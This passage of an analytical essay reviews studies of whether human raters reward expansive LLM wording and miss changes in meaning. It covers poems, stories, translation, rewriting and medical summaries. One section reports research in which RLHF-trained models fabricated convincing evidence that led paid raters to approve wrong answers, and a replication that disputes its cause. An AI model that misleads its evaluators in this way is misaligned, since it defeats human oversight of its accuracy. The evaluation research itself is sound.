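The result for Arena users supports this case, because it suggests that a crowd doesn't reward every flourish. The lack of a link for the experts is harder to believe, and the most likely explanation is that GPT-5 is bad at detecting phrases that don't fit. On a scale from 0 to 100 that penalises both missed phrases and false alarms, it scored about 41 at finding the phrases that professional writers considered original, but only about 14 at finding those they thought didn't fit.

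Wording can also fit a passage without being faithful to the source. The rewrite with the tumbling sales would fit a business report. Readers can therefore be good at rejecting clumsy embellishments and still accept a smooth one that changes the meaning.

### Pleasant poems and short sentences

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) found that raters didn't prefer the most original poem, as they should if they had a general weakness for creative or dramatic writing. The paper compared the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model, which has learned only to predict text, with two aligned versions of it, which developers had trained further to follow instructions and produce answers that people like.

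Each model wrote five four-line poems on each of four topics (coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones), for a total of 15 poems per topic. Raters recruited through the online platform Prolific compared random pairs of poems on the same topic. Some raters judged which poem was more original, others which was more pleasant, and others which they preferred, so that one question wouldn't influence the answer to another. West and Potts ran 60 comparisons for each topic and question, 720 in all, and ranked the poems with a variant of the Bradley–Terry model.

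They then compared the rankings using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. Across the four topics, the average correlation with preference was 0.34 for pleasantness and −0.08 for originality. The base model wrote the most original poem on all four topics. Its poem was the preferred one on only one topic and was never the most pleasant. One of its coffee poems has neurotransmitters that "go insane", while an aligned model's poem calls coffee "a soothing friend".

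The base model's line is arguably more vivid, so this result counts against the view that raters always prefer intensity. It also gives the defenders only modest support, since 0.34 leaves most of the variation in preference unexplained. The experiment was small, with each poem appearing in about eight comparisons per question, which makes the rankings rough and probably weakens every correlation. West and Potts doubt that crowd preference is a good guide to artistic merit. They suspect that training models on such preferences pushes them towards agreeable writing and away from originality.

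Results for prose fiction are also mixed. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compared 60 pairs of roughly 500-word stories, each pair written from the same premise. One story came from a reasoning model, which developers train to work through a problem before answering, and the other from an ordinary model. Forty pairs compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o, and twenty compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. Seven undergraduates studying English or psychology judged every pair without knowing which models wrote the stories, and had to pick a winner.

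For each pair, the researchers calculated how much longer the reasoning model's sentences were and what share of readers preferred its story. Across the 60 pairs the correlation was −0.59, so fewer readers tended to prefer the reasoning model's story when its sentences were relatively longer. This relationship comes mainly from the GPT pairs, where the correlation was −0.55. GPT-4o's sentences averaged 18.9 words and GPT-5's about 12. In the 20 DeepSeek pairs, where the two models wrote sentences of nearly equal length, the correlation was −0.25 and not statistically significant.

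The business students in Marco and colleagues' data tended to prefer synopses with longer sentences, whereas readers in the story comparison preferred stories with shorter ones. The texts and readers differed in many other ways, but the contrast is evidence against a general rule that ordinary readers like long, elaborate sentences. The story result doesn't prove that short sentences caused the preference, since GPT-5 and GPT-4o differ in far more than sentence length.

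Over all 60 pairs, longer stories tended to be less preferred, with a correlation of −0.34. But combining the two model families makes length look like a fault because readers leaned towards GPT-5 over GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 over DeepSeek-R1, and the preferred model in each family wrote shorter stories. Within each family, the correlation was slightly positive and not significant, at 0.19 for GPT and 0.24 for DeepSeek. R1's stories were longer than V3's in every pair, by 95 words on average, but the size of the gap didn't predict which pairs R1 would win. With only 20 pairs, a correlation would have to reach about 0.44 to be significant, so a moderate effect of length could have gone undetected. The researchers had also asked for stories of similar length, which left little room for padding to help or hurt.

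### How far individuals depart from the average

On overall preference, any two of the seven students agreed 51.9% of the time on average, compared with 50% expected by chance. One student chose the reasoning model's story in 80% of pairs, and another chose it in 36.7%.

The researchers attribute this to taste. Besides their overall preference, readers had picked the better story for authenticity, empathy, engagement, emotional effect and narrative complexity. Different readers' overall choices followed different qualities. For six of the seven readers, the quality that best matched the overall choice did so with a kappa between 0.47 and 0.83, which random clicking wouldn't produce. But a reader who has already settled on a favorite may also credit it with more empathy or depth, which would raise the match even if the reader had no stable taste. The researchers cite three pairs on which all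 seven agreed as evidence that the readers could recognise a clear difference in quality. Seven people tossing coins would agree on about one pair in sixty, so three is suggestive at most. Asking the same readers again a month later would be a better test.

An ensemble of model judges favored the reasoning model's story in 59 of the 60 pairs, while 55.2% of human votes went to the reasoning model's stories. This illustrates the defenders' worry about overruling readers, since replacing people with a fixed standard can produce a confident verdict where readers are divided.

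In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) looked for similar differences among users of Chatbot Arena. From a public dataset of 13,383 users, they selected the 115 who had voted at least 25 times. They ranked up to 20 models separately for each person and compared each ranking with the one based on everyone's votes. The average rank correlation was 0.43 with Elo ratings and 0.04 with the Bradley–Terry model. With the Bradley–Terry model, 57% of users had a correlation below 0.1.

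Taken literally, the Bradley–Terry figure means that a typical user can learn almost nothing from the public ranking about which models they would prefer. Gârbacea and colleagues conclude roughly this and call for separate rankings for different kinds of user, but they had very few votes from which to estimate each user's ranking. The average user in the sample had made 59 different requests, so if the models had appeared equally often, each would have been in about six of that user's comparisons. Even a person with exactly average taste would get an erratic ranking from so few votes, particularly under Bradley–Terry, which can assign extreme strengths to a model that won or lost all of its few comparisons. Elo is less prone to this because its updates are small. The same votes gave 0.43 under Elo and 0.04 under Bradley–Terry, which suggests that much of the apparent disagreement comes from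 the method.

Some of the differences between users seem to be systematic. Gârbacea and colleagues used the topics and style of people's requests to predict their individual ratings of the models. This reduced the error by 35% for Elo and 12% for Bradley–Terry, compared with assuming that everyone has the average ratings. They measured the improvement on only 18 users and had used the same 18 to choose the design of the prediction model, so the figures are probably too favorable. The differences also may not reflect taste in prose. A programmer and a novelist could like the same style and still rank the models differently, because one model is better at code and another at dialogue.

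### Where the defence works

The case for fuller and more vivid wording is strongest in fiction, which has no source to misrepresent. If general readers enjoy a story that critics find overwritten, the critics can explain what they dislike, but they can't show that the readers were wrong to enjoy it. An evaluator could report the two groups' preferences separately instead of deciding between them.

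Relying on readers' judgment also works fairly well for open questions. Someone who asks how vaccines work may need the example or comparison that a longer answer includes, and is in a good position to judge whether it made the explanation clearer or more interesting. But readers can't tell from the prose whether the example is accurate.

Someone who asks for a rewrite with the same meaning, however, has made meaning the top priority, so an evaluator who rejects the rewrite with the tumbling sales is enforcing the user's choice. For rewriting, then, the argument about authority supports the critics. The evidence for the defence doesn't cover rewriting either. Its stories, poems and synopses show what people enjoy reading, but none of the studies tested whether readers thought a text had kept the meaning of a source.

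Vividness can be a real advantage even in rewriting. Most people would probably rather read that rain "hammered down" than that it rained heavily, and a rater who penalized the livelier version would be making the opposite mistake to the one the critics describe. When a user asks only for a "punchier" sentence, the rater has to guess how much change the user wants, and choosing the livelier version may be the correct guess.

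## Do raters miss the change in meaning or accept it?

Suppose two raters both choose the rewrite that says sales tumbled. One missed the word "slightly" in the source. The other noticed it but decided that a livelier sentence was worth a little exaggeration. The Bradley–Terry model treats their votes identically, but they support opposite views. The first rater made a mistake by their own standards, as the critics allege, while the second had the kind of informed preference that the defence depends on.

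The two raters also need different remedies. A rater who missed the shift needs help seeing it, perhaps more time or an interface that highlights what has changed. Highlighting wouldn't help a rater who saw the shift and weighed it differently from the evaluator, so the evaluator has to accept the vote or say openly that the task rules it out.

A third kind of rater might compare "fell slightly" with "tumbling" and think they mean much the same thing. Annotators in the Wührl study agreed only weakly about such changes, so raters like this may be fairly common.

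Preferences alone can't separate these people. Researchers also have to find out which changes raters can detect.

### Errors that barely lower the overall score

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, measured both, mostly in different people. They collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and answers to "how to" questions. Four language models wrote most of them, and the rest were human-written texts from the same datasets.

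One group of crowd workers checked each output for ten errors, answering yes or no to each:

- harmful content
- bad grammar or spelling
- acting like a person or offering to do things a chatbot can't
- repetition
- refusing a reasonable request
- wrong format or length
- irrelevance
- factual error
- inconsistency with the request
- self-contradiction

An output is inconsistent if it misrepresents or changes information in the request, so an inconsistent summary is unfaithful. A second group gave each output an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important.

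Hosking and colleagues then used a Lasso regression to predict the overall scores from the errors:

predicted score = b_0 − b_1 · e_1 − b_2 · e_2 − ... − b_10 · e_10

Here e_1 is 1 if the output contains the first error and 0 if it doesn't, and b_1 is the weight of that error, the number of points it takes off the score. An ordinary regression finds the weights that best predict the scores. A Lasso adds a penalty that grows with the size of the weights, so an error keeps a weight above zero only if including it improves the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty.

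Six of the ten error types kept a nonzero weight in the Lasso regression. Refusal had the largest penalty, while factual errors and inconsistency had much smaller ones. Rarity doesn't explain this difference. A Lasso shrinks the weights of rarer errors more, but crowd workers marked refusals in only about 2% of outputs, compared with about 6% each for factual errors and inconsistency.

The people giving overall scores may have missed these errors, or they may have noticed them and not cared much. The people marking errors may also have been unreliable, which would weaken any link with the scores. They agreed least on factual errors, at 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, and most on refusals, at 0.94.

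Another result suggests that raters had missed errors. The people with the checklist also gave overall scores, and these were more closely related to almost every type of error than the other group's scores were. If raters normally saw the errors and dismissed them, a checklist should have made little difference. But people can also infer from a checklist what the researchers consider important, and Hosking and colleagues describe the result as priming. This time the same people also marked the errors and gave the scores, so some of the closer match would be expected anyway.

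The checklist even changed which model ranked first. People who only scored the outputs gave Falcon 40B an average of 3.79 and MPT 30B 3.76, while those who had checked for errors gave Falcon 3.66 and MPT 3.77. Critics would expect this reversal, because crowd workers had marked 8.1% of Falcon's outputs as inconsistent and 3.1% of MPT's. However, Falcon's lead had been just 0.03 points, and its outputs were also more often irrelevant or wrongly formatted.

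### Fewer errors caught in assertive text

In their second study, Hosking and colleagues varied the tone of outputs from five models by adding instructions that the raters couldn't see. They told the models to be cautious and uncertain, to be authoritative and persuasive, to use simple language, or to use complex language, and they left some outputs without an added instruction. Separate groups of crowd workers scored the quality of the 1,500 outputs, marked their errors, and rated how assertive and complex they were.

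A change of tone might also change how many errors a model actually makes. To estimate the true rates, Hosking and his co-authors themselves labelled 300 of the examples for each type of error. The table gives the percentage of outputs with each error, excluding refusals.

| Instruction to the model | Inconsistency: crowd | Inconsistency: authors | Factual errors: crowd | Factual errors: authors |
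|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 15.2 | 4.3 | 20.3 |
| Cautious | 8.5 | 14.6 | 7.1 | 12.5 |
| Assertive | 2.6 | 19.3 | 2.2 | 24.6 |
| Simple language | 4.1 | 16.7 | 5.1 | 25.0 |
| Complex language | 2.4 | 10.2 | 4.4 | 18.6 |

Crowd workers marked too few errors in every row, especially in assertive text. They marked more than half as many inconsistencies as the authors did in cautious outputs, but about a seventh as many in assertive ones. Complexity had a less regular effect.

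These crowd workers were told to check for changes to the information in the request and to look up facts on Google or Wikipedia, not to choose a favourite. When they left a change unmarked, they had either missed it or didn't consider it an error, so a taste for confident prose can't explain the result directly. The authors may have applied a stricter standard than the crowd, but that alone wouldn't explain why the gap grew with assertiveness.

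The main weakness is that the authors served as the experts. They knew the hypothesis and could recognise an assertive output from its wording. They also labelled only about 60 outputs per instruction, so the difference between 15.2% and 19.3% inconsistency is about two outputs. The crowd's rates are based on several times as many outputs, so the fall from 8.5% to 2.6% is better supported than the rise in the authors' rates.

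More assertive outputs also scored higher for quality (a correlation of 0.68), as did more complex ones (0.53). Hosking and colleagues accept that the cause could run either way, because raters may judge a good answer to be confident. Refusals may account for part of the correlation with assertiveness, because they tend to sound timid and score badly, and the cautious instruction raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%. Hosking and colleagues excluded refusals from the error comparison but don't say whether they also excluded them from the correlations.

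Assertiveness is closest to a shift in certainty, such as changing "may shorten recovery" to "shortens recovery", and is not the same as vividness. If the result carries over to rewriting, raters would find such a shift hard to catch partly because it makes the sentence sound more confident. The models date from 2023, but the finding is about the raters, who have had less reason to change since then.

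### Raters paid to be right

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, paid people for correct judgments rather than asking which outputs they preferred. They hired 35 native English speakers, many of them teachers, writers or editors. Each saw a long passage, a question about it, two possible answers, and a model's argument for one of them. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right, and earned $3 if they chose correctly and $1.50 if they didn't. For a second task, ten students who had programmed in Python had ten minutes to decide whether a model's program was correct, and could run it on their own test inputs.

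Both groups judged models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way of training with a reward model. Wen and colleagues trained the question-answering model with two different reward models, one that had learned from people's judgments of similar arguments and one that had learned from Arena votes. They had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model for the programming task, so they rewarded programs for passing two easy tests. They chose easy tests because students in a pilot study had mostly relied on simple ones.

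| Task and source of reward | Raters' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs that raters approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Guessing between two possible answers would give an error rate of 50%. In the first row, people did worse than that after the models were trained. They approved more of the models' outputs, although the models had hardly become more accurate.

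People tried at least as hard when judging the trained models. They used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after the model was trained, and the students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540). The trained question-answering models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently. Before training, a model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, and people noticed.

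Approving a wrong answer cost these raters money, so they had no reason to accept one knowingly. The study therefore measures missed errors more cleanly than a preference vote could. But the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or several thousand words, which few people can read in three minutes, so raters had to rely heavily on the model's argument. Someone judging a summary of a long report is similarly dependent on the model, but someone judging a one-sentence rewrite can read the whole original.

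Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute that ordinary preference training caused the increase. They inspected the code and found that it cut the stories short during training. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86 to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough of the story to answer the question. Because the reward model also received none of the story, training could teach the model to sound right but not to answer correctly.

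Chandna and colleagues reran the training for the second row of the table, giving both models the whole story and making other changes, including a switch from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original setup. They report that Wen and colleagues defended restricting the information as realistic, since human evaluators often work without the full text too.

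This replication covers only one of the three settings and doesn't repeat the human study. When Chandna and colleagues cut the stories again but kept Llama 3.1, accuracy stayed near chance but didn't fall as the reward rose, so the missing text can't fully explain the original result. Their work weakens the claim that standard training teaches models to mislead people, but it doesn't change what the raters did when they saw these arguments. Raters had approved between 30 and 47% of the wrong outputs even before that training.

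### Programmers who could test the answers

Programmers can often run an answer to see whether it works, which should make errors easier to catch. Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023), in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, asked 12 programmers, 11 of them students, to compare a person's answer with ChatGPT's for questions from Stack Overflow, a help site for programmers. The ChatGPT answers came from the free version, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and were wrong for five of the eight questions.

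Participants rated each answer's correctness, then chose the one they preferred. They could search the web and run code, but couldn't look up the question on Stack Overflow or put it to ChatGPT. Each participant had 20 minutes and got through about five questions.

In the study by Kabir and colleagues, participants failed to recognise incorrect answers 39% of the time. They preferred ChatGPT's answer in 35% of comparisons, and 77% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were incorrect. The same people judged correctness and stated a preference, so the study could have shown whether they missed the errors or accepted them, but Kabir and colleagues don't report how far the two judgments overlapped. The percentages are consistent with either explanation. If all eight questions came up equally often, the 56 comparisons would include about 35 wrong ChatGPT answers. Participants would have missed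 the errors in about 14 of these answers and preferred about 15 of them. They may have missed the errors in nearly all of the 15 they preferred, or known that most of them were wrong.

The follow-up interviews mostly suggest that the programmers missed the errors. Ten of the 12 named correctness as a main reason for their preferences. Seven said that logical, thorough and readable explanations had led them to believe a wrong answer. In those cases they took style as evidence of accuracy rather than weighing one against the other.

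Four participants also liked ChatGPT's structured, polite language for its own sake, and one said, "It feels like it's trying to teach me something". With so few participants, the study can show that both happen but not how often. Rating correctness before choosing may also have made participants care about it more than they normally would.

### Crowd workers and professional translators

If raters miss changes in meaning because checking is difficult, people with more skill should catch more of them. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) tested this by giving crowd workers and professional translators the same scale. Raters saw the source beside the translation and scored each segment from 0 for nonsense to 6 for perfect meaning and grammar. The translations came from a 2020 news translation competition and included some by people. The table shows average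 scores for five of the ten English–German versions.

| Translation | Crowd workers | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Human B | 5.31 | 5.16 |
| Human A | 5.20 | 4.90 |
| Human paraphrase | 5.04 | 4.32 |
| Highest-scoring machine | 5.11 | 3.95 |
| Lowest-scoring machine | 4.85 | 3.32 |

The crowd's average scores for the ten versions fall within half a point of one another, while the professionals' span nearly two points. For Chinese-to-English translation, the crowd ranked a machine translation first and one of the two human translations seventh, but the professionals ranked both human translations highest.

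Freitag and colleagues also had a separate group of professionals mark individual errors, and accuracy errors accounted for most of the gap between human and machine translations. The crowd workers' scale asked directly about meaning, not about whether good prose made up for errors, so they probably missed many of these errors rather than accepted them. Careless scoring could also have narrowed the range of the crowd workers' scores, as it may have done in Wu and Aji's study.

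Even skilled raters miss errors when the evaluation doesn't show them the text they need. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) points out that some errors are apparent only from the surrounding sentences, so raters who see one sentence at a time can't detect them.

The ratings of the human paraphrase complicate the critics' case. Linguists had reworded an existing translation as much as they could, using synonyms and different sentence structures. Professionals scored it above every machine translation, but crowd workers scored it slightly below two of them. Freitag and colleagues conclude that crowd workers prefer literal translations, which are easier to rate. This is consistent with people relying on cues that are quick to check, but not with a general taste for free or elaborate wording. When raters can see the source, closeness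 to its wording may be the quickest cue to check.

Professional translators sometimes change the meaning themselves. In the error marking, human translations lost more points per segment for added content than machine translations (0.067 against 0.025 from English to German, and 0.110 against 0.025 from Chinese to English). Freitag and colleagues suspect that human translators give up some accuracy for fluency. Presumably these translators understood the source and thought the additions worthwhile, although other professionals marked them as errors. Tan and colleagues' annotators were also willing to accept slightly less accuracy for better prose.

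### An experiment that would separate the two

None of these studies asks the same person for a preference, checks what that person noticed, and then lets them choose again. An experiment on rewriting could do so in three steps:

1. A rater reads a source and two rewrites, one faithful and one expansive, and picks the better one. The researchers have planted a single meaning shift in the expansive version.
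2. The rater marks any words in either rewrite that change the source's meaning.
3. If the rater hasn't marked the planted shift, the researchers point it out. The rater then picks again.

Raters have to state their preference before they are asked to look for errors, because that request may change what they value. In an invented example, 620 of 1,000 raters initially choose the expansive rewrite.

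| What the 620 raters did next | Raters |
|---|---|
| Marked the shift and switched to the faithful rewrite | 210 |
| Marked the shift and kept the expansive rewrite | 140 |
| Didn't mark the shift, but switched once they saw it | 150 |
| Didn't mark the shift, and kept the expansive rewrite once they saw it | 120 |

In this example, 360 of the 620 raters (58%) switched, which suggests they missed the shift when they first voted. The other 260 kept their choice. If the 380 raters who began with the faithful rewrite all stayed with it, the expansive version's win rate would fall from 62% to 26%.

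The researchers would also need to ask the 260 raters why they didn't switch. Suppose 80 say the two versions mean the same thing, while the other 180 agree that the meaning changed but still prefer the expansive version. Only the 180 have clearly accepted the change, because the 80 disagree with the researchers about whether there was one.

Some of the 360 may have switched because they thought the researchers wanted them to. To estimate how many, the researchers could repeat the steps with a second group of 1,000, using a vivid rewrite that keeps the meaning and pointing out a harmless change of wording. If 620 of them first chose the vivid version and 62 of those then switched, social pressure would explain switches by about 10% of the 620 in the first group. Subtracting 62 from 360 leaves 298, or 48% of that 620, as a better estimate of how many had missed the change in meaning.

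Other raters may keep their first choice just to look consistent, which would make acceptance seem more common than it is. First impressions can also affect which errors people mark. Hosking and colleagues included some outputs that answered a different request. Raters correctly marked these as less relevant and less consistent with the request, but they also marked them as less factual and more self-contradictory, which the mismatch doesn't justify. Raters who already like the expansive rewrite may similarly be less likely to notice its errors. A third group could avoid both problems by marking shifts in meaning first and then choosing only once. If the expansive version won much less than 26% of those comparisons, some of the apparent acceptance in the first group was probably reluctance to switch.

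The results would also show how much help raters need. The 210 who marked the shift and switched needed only to be asked to look for changes, which takes an evaluator almost no effort. The 150 who switched after the researchers pointed out the shift had looked for changes and missed it, so someone would have to find such shifts for them. Researchers could repeat the test with different kinds of shift and longer sources, since a rater who easily spots "tumbling" in a single sentence might not notice a missing "may" in a summary of a forty-page document.

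## Are larger models more expansive and less faithful?

Raters who miss changes of meaning do little harm to a ranking if every system makes such changes equally often, but they do more harm if the more capable systems make more of them. One version of the critics' case is that larger models embellish more and that raters reward the embellishments. These models have more parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and usually a better command of style.

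That combines three claims, any of which could be false:

1. Larger models write more expansively than smaller ones.
2. Expansive wording changes the meaning more often than plain wording.
3. Raters prefer larger models' outputs because of that wording.

Larger models could be more expansive without being less faithful, even if expansive rewrites change the meaning more often than plain ones. In an invented example, a large model writes expansively in 60% of its rewrites and a small one in 40%. If both change the meaning in 30% of their expansive rewrites and 10% of their plain ones, the large model changes the meaning in 22% of its rewrites overall and the small one in 18%. But a larger model may make fewer mistakes in both kinds of rewrite. If the large model changes the meaning in only 20% of its expansive rewrites and 5% of its plain ones, its overall rate is 14%, lower than the small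 model's.

### A small model and its teacher

The study of Phi Silica by Tadimeti and colleagues comes closest to testing these claims on rewriting. Phi Silica is a 3.3-billion-parameter model that Microsoft designed for devices with limited computing power. The researchers collected short texts from public slide decks and had GPT-5-Chat rewrite 93,000 of them at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most likely next word. They then trained Phi Silica to imitate these cautious rewrites. GPT-5-Chat scored each model's rewrites of about 1,000 other texts on a scale of 1 to 5 and also chose winners in side-by-side comparisons.

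| | Phi Silica before training | Phi Silica after training | GPT-5-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness of meaning | 4.75 | 4.92 | 4.94 |
| Avoiding invented content | 4.27 | 4.76 | 4.79 |
| Tone | 4.10 | 4.52 | 4.49 |
| Novelty | 3.59 | 2.92 | 3.13 |
| Grammar and fluency | 4.95 | 4.97 | 4.98 |
| Comparisons won against GPT-5-Chat | 22.34% | 29.66% | – |

The large model was no less faithful than the small one by these scores. The least faithful rewrites came from Phi Silica before the extra training, and they also had the most novel wording. One of them changed "A.A." to "Al-Anon", a different organisation.

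GPT-5-Chat won 64.29% of its comparisons with the trained Phi Silica. Novelty of wording accounts for 0.21 of the 0.24 points between their total scores. But novelty alone doesn't seem to explain the votes, since the untrained Phi Silica had the most novel wording and won least often. Novel wording might help only when the meaning is intact, but we can't tell this from average scores.

Two simpler explanations are possible. Most of the scores are close to the maximum of 5, so the judge may have chosen winners based on differences too small for the scale to record. The judge also wrote one of the two rewrites in every pair, and *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that model judges tend to overrate their own work. In either case, the 64.29% measures only GPT-5-Chat's choices, not people's.

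The study's only human evidence comes from the pilot, in which raters penalised subtle shifts in meaning. It points against the critics' claim, because those raters should have voted against a model that dramatised its source. Tadimeti and colleagues used the pilot to adjust the judge's instructions until its decisions resembled people's, but they don't report how closely the judge matched the raters.

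Phi Silica, the small model, embellished at least one slide after training on cautious examples, which suggests that the pilot's strictness didn't fully carry over. The slide listed "Interchangeable, Not Interchangeable, New for Old, Old for New", and Phi Silica changed this to "Exchangeable, Incompatible, Replacement, Upgrade". Its developers, Tadimeti and colleagues, describe the rewrite as more expressive and better suited to the context. But two parts can fail to be interchangeable without being incompatible, and "Upgrade" is a guess at what "Old for New" means.

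### Do larger models write more expansively?

Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, reports that larger models use more words, as we would expect if they elaborate more. He tested 31 models, from 0.5 to 405 billion parameters, on 1,485 benchmark problems. On 7.7% of the problems, the larger models scored 28.4 percentage points lower than the smaller ones. Hakim attributes this to wordiness that grows with size and leads the larger models into errors. When he made them answer briefly, their accuracy rose by 26 points.

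Those 114 problems are the ones on which large models happened to do badly, so some of the gap may be chance. They also have right answers, so the extra words are probably explanation rather than vivid description.

*Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) measured unnecessary length more directly, using requests that call for a short reply. Length didn't rise steadily with a model's capability or from one generation to the next, and the paper concludes that scale doesn't inherently make replies needlessly long. It suggests that developers could probably remove the excess through training.

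Expansive wording involves more than wordiness. *Small Language Models can Outperform Humans in Short Creative Writing* (Marco, Rello and Gonzalo, 2024) examines style in film synopses that three models wrote for the same 60 titles. One was BART-large, a small model from 2019, whose synopses business students tended to prefer over human ones. The other two, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, are much larger. A linguist annotated all three sets.

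| | BART-large | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synopses with a surprising association | 15.0% | 3.3% | 1.6% |
| Synopses with at least one cliché | 83.3% | 100% | 26.7% |
| Synopses that don't contradict themselves | 68.3% | 95.0% | 100% |
| Average length of the longest quarter | 142 words | 134 words | 90 words |

The larger models were more consistent and less surprising, and GPT-4o's longest synopses were much shorter than BART-large's. Marco and colleagues suggest a trade-off between size and creativity. However, one person identified the surprises, and found them in only nine synopses from BART-large, two from GPT-3.5 and one from GPT-4o. BART-large had also trained on some 42,000 film synopses, whereas the GPT models received only a one-line request to invent one. The smaller model's surprises may have come from the people who wrote those film synopses.

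Heightened emotion would be another sign of embellishment. Castaldo, Monti and Castilho (2026), in *Emotion Profiling in LLM-Based Literary Translation*, looked for it in Italian translations of 121 passages from Margaret Atwood's novel *Oryx and Crake*. None of the three models used more emotional vocabulary than the professional translator. Words from a dictionary of emotional vocabulary made up 33.3% of the professional's translation, 33.0% of GPT-3.5's, 32.7% of GPT-4's and 31.4% of the translation by Mistral, the smallest model.

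The models also often missed the emotional high points. Castaldo and colleagues took the 20 most intense sentences in the human translation and checked whether each model's version came close in intensity. GPT-3.5 came close in five sentences, and GPT-4 and Mistral in six each. (The paper gives these rates as 38% and 46%, which would fit a total of 13 sentences, not 20.) The models were compared with one translator's Italian, not Atwood's English, so a model could have failed by being more faithful to Atwood than the translator was.

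A second test by Castaldo and colleagues gives the claim some support. They translated a million tokens (words or parts of words) of amateur Italian science fiction into English, using one model with 2 billion parameters and another with 600 million. Both translations contained more emotional words than the source, and the larger model generally added more. But the difference between the models was modest, and its direction depended on how the researchers measured emotion. The dictionary used to identify emotional words was also originally built for English, so it may match more words in the translations than in the Italian. The models differed in type as well as size, since the larger was a general language model adapted to translation and the smaller was a dedicated translation system.

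### Do larger models change the meaning more often?

In *HyperStyler*, Shin, Jeon and colleagues (2026) studied rewriting one Reddit user's comments in the style of another. Three crowd workers compared each rewrite with its source and scored how well it kept the content, with 0 for not similar, 1 for somewhat similar and 2 for similar.

The scores don't rise or fall with model size. ParaGuide, a specialised model, scored highest at 1.20, but GPT-5.4's average of 1.17 wasn't significantly different. The researchers' own system, which has fewer than a billion parameters, scored 1.15, or 1.19 when it chose the best of five attempts. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 scored lowest, at 1.07.

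All of these averages are close to "somewhat similar", so every system lost a good deal of content. Crowd workers may also have overlooked finer differences between the systems, as they seem to have done in the study by Freitag and colleagues. The workers had passed a qualification test, but it tested whether they could recognise an author's style, not spot a change of meaning.

Automatic scores from the same study look worse for GPT-5.4. One measures how far a rewrite moved from the source author's style, with higher scores for bigger changes. Another uses a model to estimate whether the source and the rewrite imply each other, with higher scores when the meaning is better preserved.

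| Model | Reddit: style change / meaning | Blogs: style change / meaning | News: style change / meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.814 / 0.702 | 0.896 / 0.713 | 0.677 / 0.860 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.856 / 0.728 | 0.885 / 0.687 | 0.719 / 0.759 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.918 / 0.597 | 0.958 / 0.526 | 0.848 / 0.718 |

On all three kinds of text, GPT-5.4 changed the style most and preserved the meaning least. This is some of the better evidence that bolder rewriting reduces faithfulness, and that a newer, stronger model may rewrite more boldly. But the automatic scores don't always match human ratings. When TinyStyler, a rival system, chose the best of five attempts, its automatic meaning score on Reddit rose from 0.626 to 0.730, while its human rating fell from 1.16 to 1.10. Shin and colleagues didn't ask people to rate GPT-4-turbo or GPT-5-mini, so nobody knows whether readers would have noticed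 the gap.

Summaries provide a more specific test. Peters and Chin-Yee counted a conclusion as broad if it did any of three things:

- dropped the quantity or group that limited a finding
- turned a past result into a present-tense truth
- recommended an action

Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion. When LLaMA 2 70B summarised them in early 2024, 51 of its summaries contained one. A year later, 89 of LLaMA 3.3 70B's summaries did. Subtracting the original 20 gives overgeneralisation rates of 31% and 69%. Both models received the same simple request at the same temperature. Both also have 70 billion parameters, so the increase can't be due to size.

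The other model families don't show a steady increase either. With the same request, the rate was 14% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 30% for GPT-4 Turbo and 45% for ChatGPT-4o, but it fell to 21% for ChatGPT-4.5. Claude 2 produced one fewer broad conclusion than the abstracts, while the rate was 11% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 20% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the figures are evidence of how faithfulness can change between generations, but not of how faithful current models are.

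A model can overgeneralise by simplifying, without using expansive wording. One abstract reported that, among patients having a hip or knee replaced for osteoarthritis, more developed blood clots within 90 days on aspirin than on enoxaparin. LLaMA 3.3 70B shortened this to say that enoxaparin "is more effective than aspirin" at preventing clots after such operations. Its version is no more dramatic than the original, but it omits the osteoarthritis and the 90-day period. A check for vivid or lengthy wording would miss this loss of faithfulness.

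### Do raters reward larger models for their wording?

Hardly any of this evidence includes people choosing between a large model's output and a small one's. Shin and colleagues asked about content and style but not about preference, and Castaldo and colleagues didn't test readers. The readers in Marco and colleagues' study compared BART-large with human writers but did not see the GPT synopses.

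Those readers do show that people can like a small model's text despite its faults. The 21 who didn't know which synopses came from the model gave its synopses a higher average score for making sense than the human ones, 2.49 against 2.13 on a scale from 0 to 4. Yet about a third of the model's synopses contradicted themselves. In one, a character's father dies in a car accident and later gets married. Readers must have missed such contradictions or not minded them much.

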